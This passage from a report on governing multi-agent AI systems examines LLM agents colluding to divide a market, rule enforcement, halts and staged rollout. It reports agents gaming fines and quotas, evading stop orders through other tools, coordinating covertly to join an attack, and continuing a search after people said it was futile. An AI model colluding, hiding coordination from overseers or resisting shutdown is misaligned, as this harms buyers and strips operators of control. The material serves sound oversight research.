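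The researchers adapted the market from a 2024 experiment. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm paid 40 a unit to make its cheaper product and 50 to make the other. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round, at the buyers' expense.

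The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, agents had no rules beyond the market's own. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on coordinating production, dividing the market or restricting output, and a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program enforced rules through warnings, fines and suspensions.

The enforcement program did not use a language model. It looked for four signs of collusion in the public record of production:

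- firms making large changes in the same direction at the same time
- firms' quantities staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

When these measures crossed fixed thresholds, the program opened a case. The firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend the firm and set its production to zero, for example for five rounds. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that could reduce a fine. The program was permitted to take only the steps listed in a file fixed before each run, and it logged each step it took. Every round, the agents read a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to recover.

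In the 2024 market, a fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which outweighs the gain of 356 if the firm pays it in more than 56% of rounds. At a fine of 100%, the firm would need to pay in only about 20% of rounds for the fine to outweigh the gain.

The researchers tested six pairs of models: three same-model pairs (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the three possible mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs in each condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

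| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings, while the prohibition had no reliable effect. With the prohibition, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. No run in any condition was fully competitive by this measure, so enforcement mainly turned severe collusion into milder forms.

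The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Reading the rules was therefore not enough to make the agents comply, and many paid fines before they did.

The main weakness is that the researchers designed both the rules and the test. The program punished concentration and specialisation, which were also what the collusion score measured. Agents that kept output low in some other way would have escaped the fines and still received a good score. Lower profits are not clear evidence of less collusion, because fines reduce profits too. The price that buyers paid would be a better test, but the published results do not include it.

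The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the penalties. Agents in the third condition received a new notice every round that told them to diversify their production, while the prohibition never changed. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice. The researchers fixed the rules before collecting the final data, so they are less likely to have tuned the rules to fit chance results. They acknowledge that they tested only two firms at a time and that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

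A separate team, Ng and Shen (2026), tested a version of these rules in another market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, they had 18 LLM agents barter three kinds of goods, and added hostile agents that took goods without delivering their own. They compared eight arrangements, including one adapted from *Institutional AI* and one in which agents could pay to punish others. Mediation, in which a neutral program can carry out a trade for both sides, performed best. The strongest attack on mediation by hostile agents run by a language model cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse. A mediated trade works more like a hard limit than a sanction, because neither side can keep the other's goods without delivering its own.

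### One owner or several

Which of these tools an operator can use depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations.

| Who governs the agents | What one organisation can do alone | What requires others |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs them all | Limit, test or shut down the whole system | Nothing, apart from help from suppliers |
| Several organisations share rules | Limit and monitor its own agents | Joint tests, shared logs, delays and market-wide halts |
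| There is no common authority | Limit its own agents and distrust all others | Identity records, reputation systems and halts across platforms |

Even a single owner can lose track of its agents, because shutting down a supervising agent may not stop the agents it started. The Australian report recommends passing every shutdown order down the chain, giving agents a fixed lifespan and capping how many can run at once.

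When agents belong to several organisations, no organisation can rely on the others to restrain their agents, because an owner that limits its agents' use of a shared resource loses out to owners that don't. An owner also makes more money if its agents collude. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared agreement require every owner to monitor its agents and pass the data to a common monitor. They also recommend a waiting period before deals become final, since no organisation can reverse a deal alone once another has acted on it.

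An owner may also misjudge which situation it is in. A company may think it controls every agent in its customer service system, but a customer can send an agent instead of writing in person. The Australian report draws its controls from existing research and discussions with industry, and does not measure how well the controls work together. It is more useful for working out who can act than for choosing between controls.

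### Releasing agents in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions in an isolated environment, then expanding as evidence accumulates. The early stages should allow only actions the operator can reverse. If the agents have several owners, these stages may need a shared test environment, because no owner can run the others' agents.

The size of each step matters because a system can look stable shortly before it fails. For the two identical routes with linear delays and a learning rate of 0.01, an even split becomes unstable at about 400 agents. The table shows how a small disturbance changes from one round to the next.

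| Number of agents | Size of the disturbance after one round |
|---|---|
| 200 | Almost zero |
| 300 | 50% of its original size |
| 380 | 90% |
| 420 | 110% |
| 500 | 150% |

An operator that adds agents gradually, starting from 200, can see disturbances taking longer to fade and stop adding agents before it reaches 400. It gets no such warning if it goes straight to 500. Operators should therefore measure how quickly the system recovers from small shocks, as well as its average performance. Slower recovery is a sign only of instability that builds up with size, so this measurement would not reveal an agent that misbehaves only when it gains access to something valuable.

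### Halting the system

Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too far too quickly, and several proposals would do the same for AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests automatic measures that start small. Signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, would first trigger higher fees or slower access for the agents involved. If that failed, the system would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified and contained the problem.

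The best evidence on halts comes from Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market. They first showed three language models a fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding. They then gave 400 simulated traders the same behaviour. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each trader sold everything in a single order and the orders arrived almost together. Without fake news, 400 traders that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

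The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other controls removed both effects. One automatically froze the agents' orders without waiting for a language model to respond, and the other, enforced outside the model, put a hard limit on losses. A halt copied from human markets may therefore miss a crash caused by agents, so an operator should test the halt's trigger against its own agents. These results come from a simulation, so they do not show how often the same controls would stop real trading unnecessarily.

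Stopping the whole system can also be hard. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model and its tool connections down to the hardware and power supply. Stopping it at one of them may not be enough, because an agent that loses access to one tool may retry, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. Reid and colleagues note that if the agents run on several companies' platforms, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads between platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried.

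If a halt freezes the twenty swinging agents, the operator should let them resume a few at a time, because restarting them all at once would let the swings continue.

### Mixing different models

The evidence is mixed on whether using several models prevents the joint failures that occur when agents run on the same model, partly because different models often make the same mistakes. The Australian report cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wang and Saxena cite another study in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 under the formula for correlated agents. Mixing the three models in Wang and Saxena's own test would not have prevented the sell-off, since all three sold everything.

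In 2025, four agents from a mixed group in AI Village, a public experiment, spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. One agent had invented the list, and another had created an empty file named after it, which the others took as proof that the list existed. The agents kept looking after people repeatedly told them there was no list.

Results conflict on whether mixing different agents reduces collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a study in which LLM agents colluded less when they differed from one another. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, however, mixed pairs without rules had a higher average collusion score (3.22) than identical pairs (2.98). Mixing models can also cause new problems if they follow different conventions, as when the driving agents pulled over to opposite sides. An operator should therefore measure how often its models fail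 on the same cases before paying for a mix of models.

### Changing the rules

Törnberg argues that nobody can design an institution once and assume it will work, because participants adapt to its rules. In one example, a journal for AI researchers requires agents to review papers to earn the right to publish. This ensures that reviews get written, but agents may write superficial ones or agree to approve one another's work. The operator then has to revise the rule, and agents can adapt to the revisions too.

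Suppose an operator sets each agent's quota for next month at the number of requests it makes this month. If a needless request lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and the larger quota raises it by 3 next month, the agent gains by making needless requests. The operator sees rising demand and raises the quotas further. It can avoid this by basing quotas on something agents can't inflate so easily, such as completed jobs.

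Adaptation also makes it hard to decide how much of the rules to reveal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues favour public rules, so that agents know what leads to a penalty and anyone can check how penalties are applied. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the conditions that trigger a halt, so that agents cannot stay just below them. The *Institutional AI* experiment does not settle this, because its notices listed the kinds of behaviour under review but not the numerical thresholds. One condition for relief from a fine was a concentration index of at most 0.65. A firm could meet this condition with 77% of a product's market, compared with 64% under competition in the 2024 market. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and penalties, keep the exact thresholds private, and judge success by a measure that triggers no penalty.

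Frequent rule changes weaken penalties that take effect over time. The agent in the earlier example gains 100 with a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed 500 to deter it. If the penalty is exclusion and the agent loses 60 per round, nine rounds are enough, because it loses 540. But if there is a 10% chance after each round that the operator rewrites the rule and lets the agent back in, the average loss from a nine-round exclusion falls to 368, and the exclusion must last 18 rounds to deter the agent. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is only 300 even when the exclusion is permanent, so no length is enough. Frequent changes also leave agents too little time to adapt, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule works. An operator can reduce both problems by revising rules on fixed dates, letting existing penalties finish, and using halts for emergencies between those dates.

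Informal practices can matter more than the written rules, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of them. Törnberg recounts that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Closing their communication channel would not necessarily erase conventions that agents had already saved in their files or memories.

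A new rule may destroy useful informal practices. If five of the ten agents have got used to the shared server and the other five to their private ones, the total wait is already at its lowest. A rule that rotates places on the shared server would be fairer, but it might bring back the overshooting while the agents learn it. An operator should therefore look at what the agents do before changing a rule.

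Törnberg proposes testing new rules on matched populations, with the same models and tasks but different rules. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers with published, numbered versions of its rules and a public record of decisions, but reports no results yet. He adds that such experiments can show whether agents pursue the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

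The populations being compared have to be separate. Suppose an operator tests the toll of 0.45 hours on five of the ten agents, while all ten can use the same server. The five without the toll all use the server and wait half an hour each, while the other five stay away and wait an hour each. Comparing the two groups makes the toll seem to double the wait, although it has cut the total wait from as much as 10 hours to 7.5.
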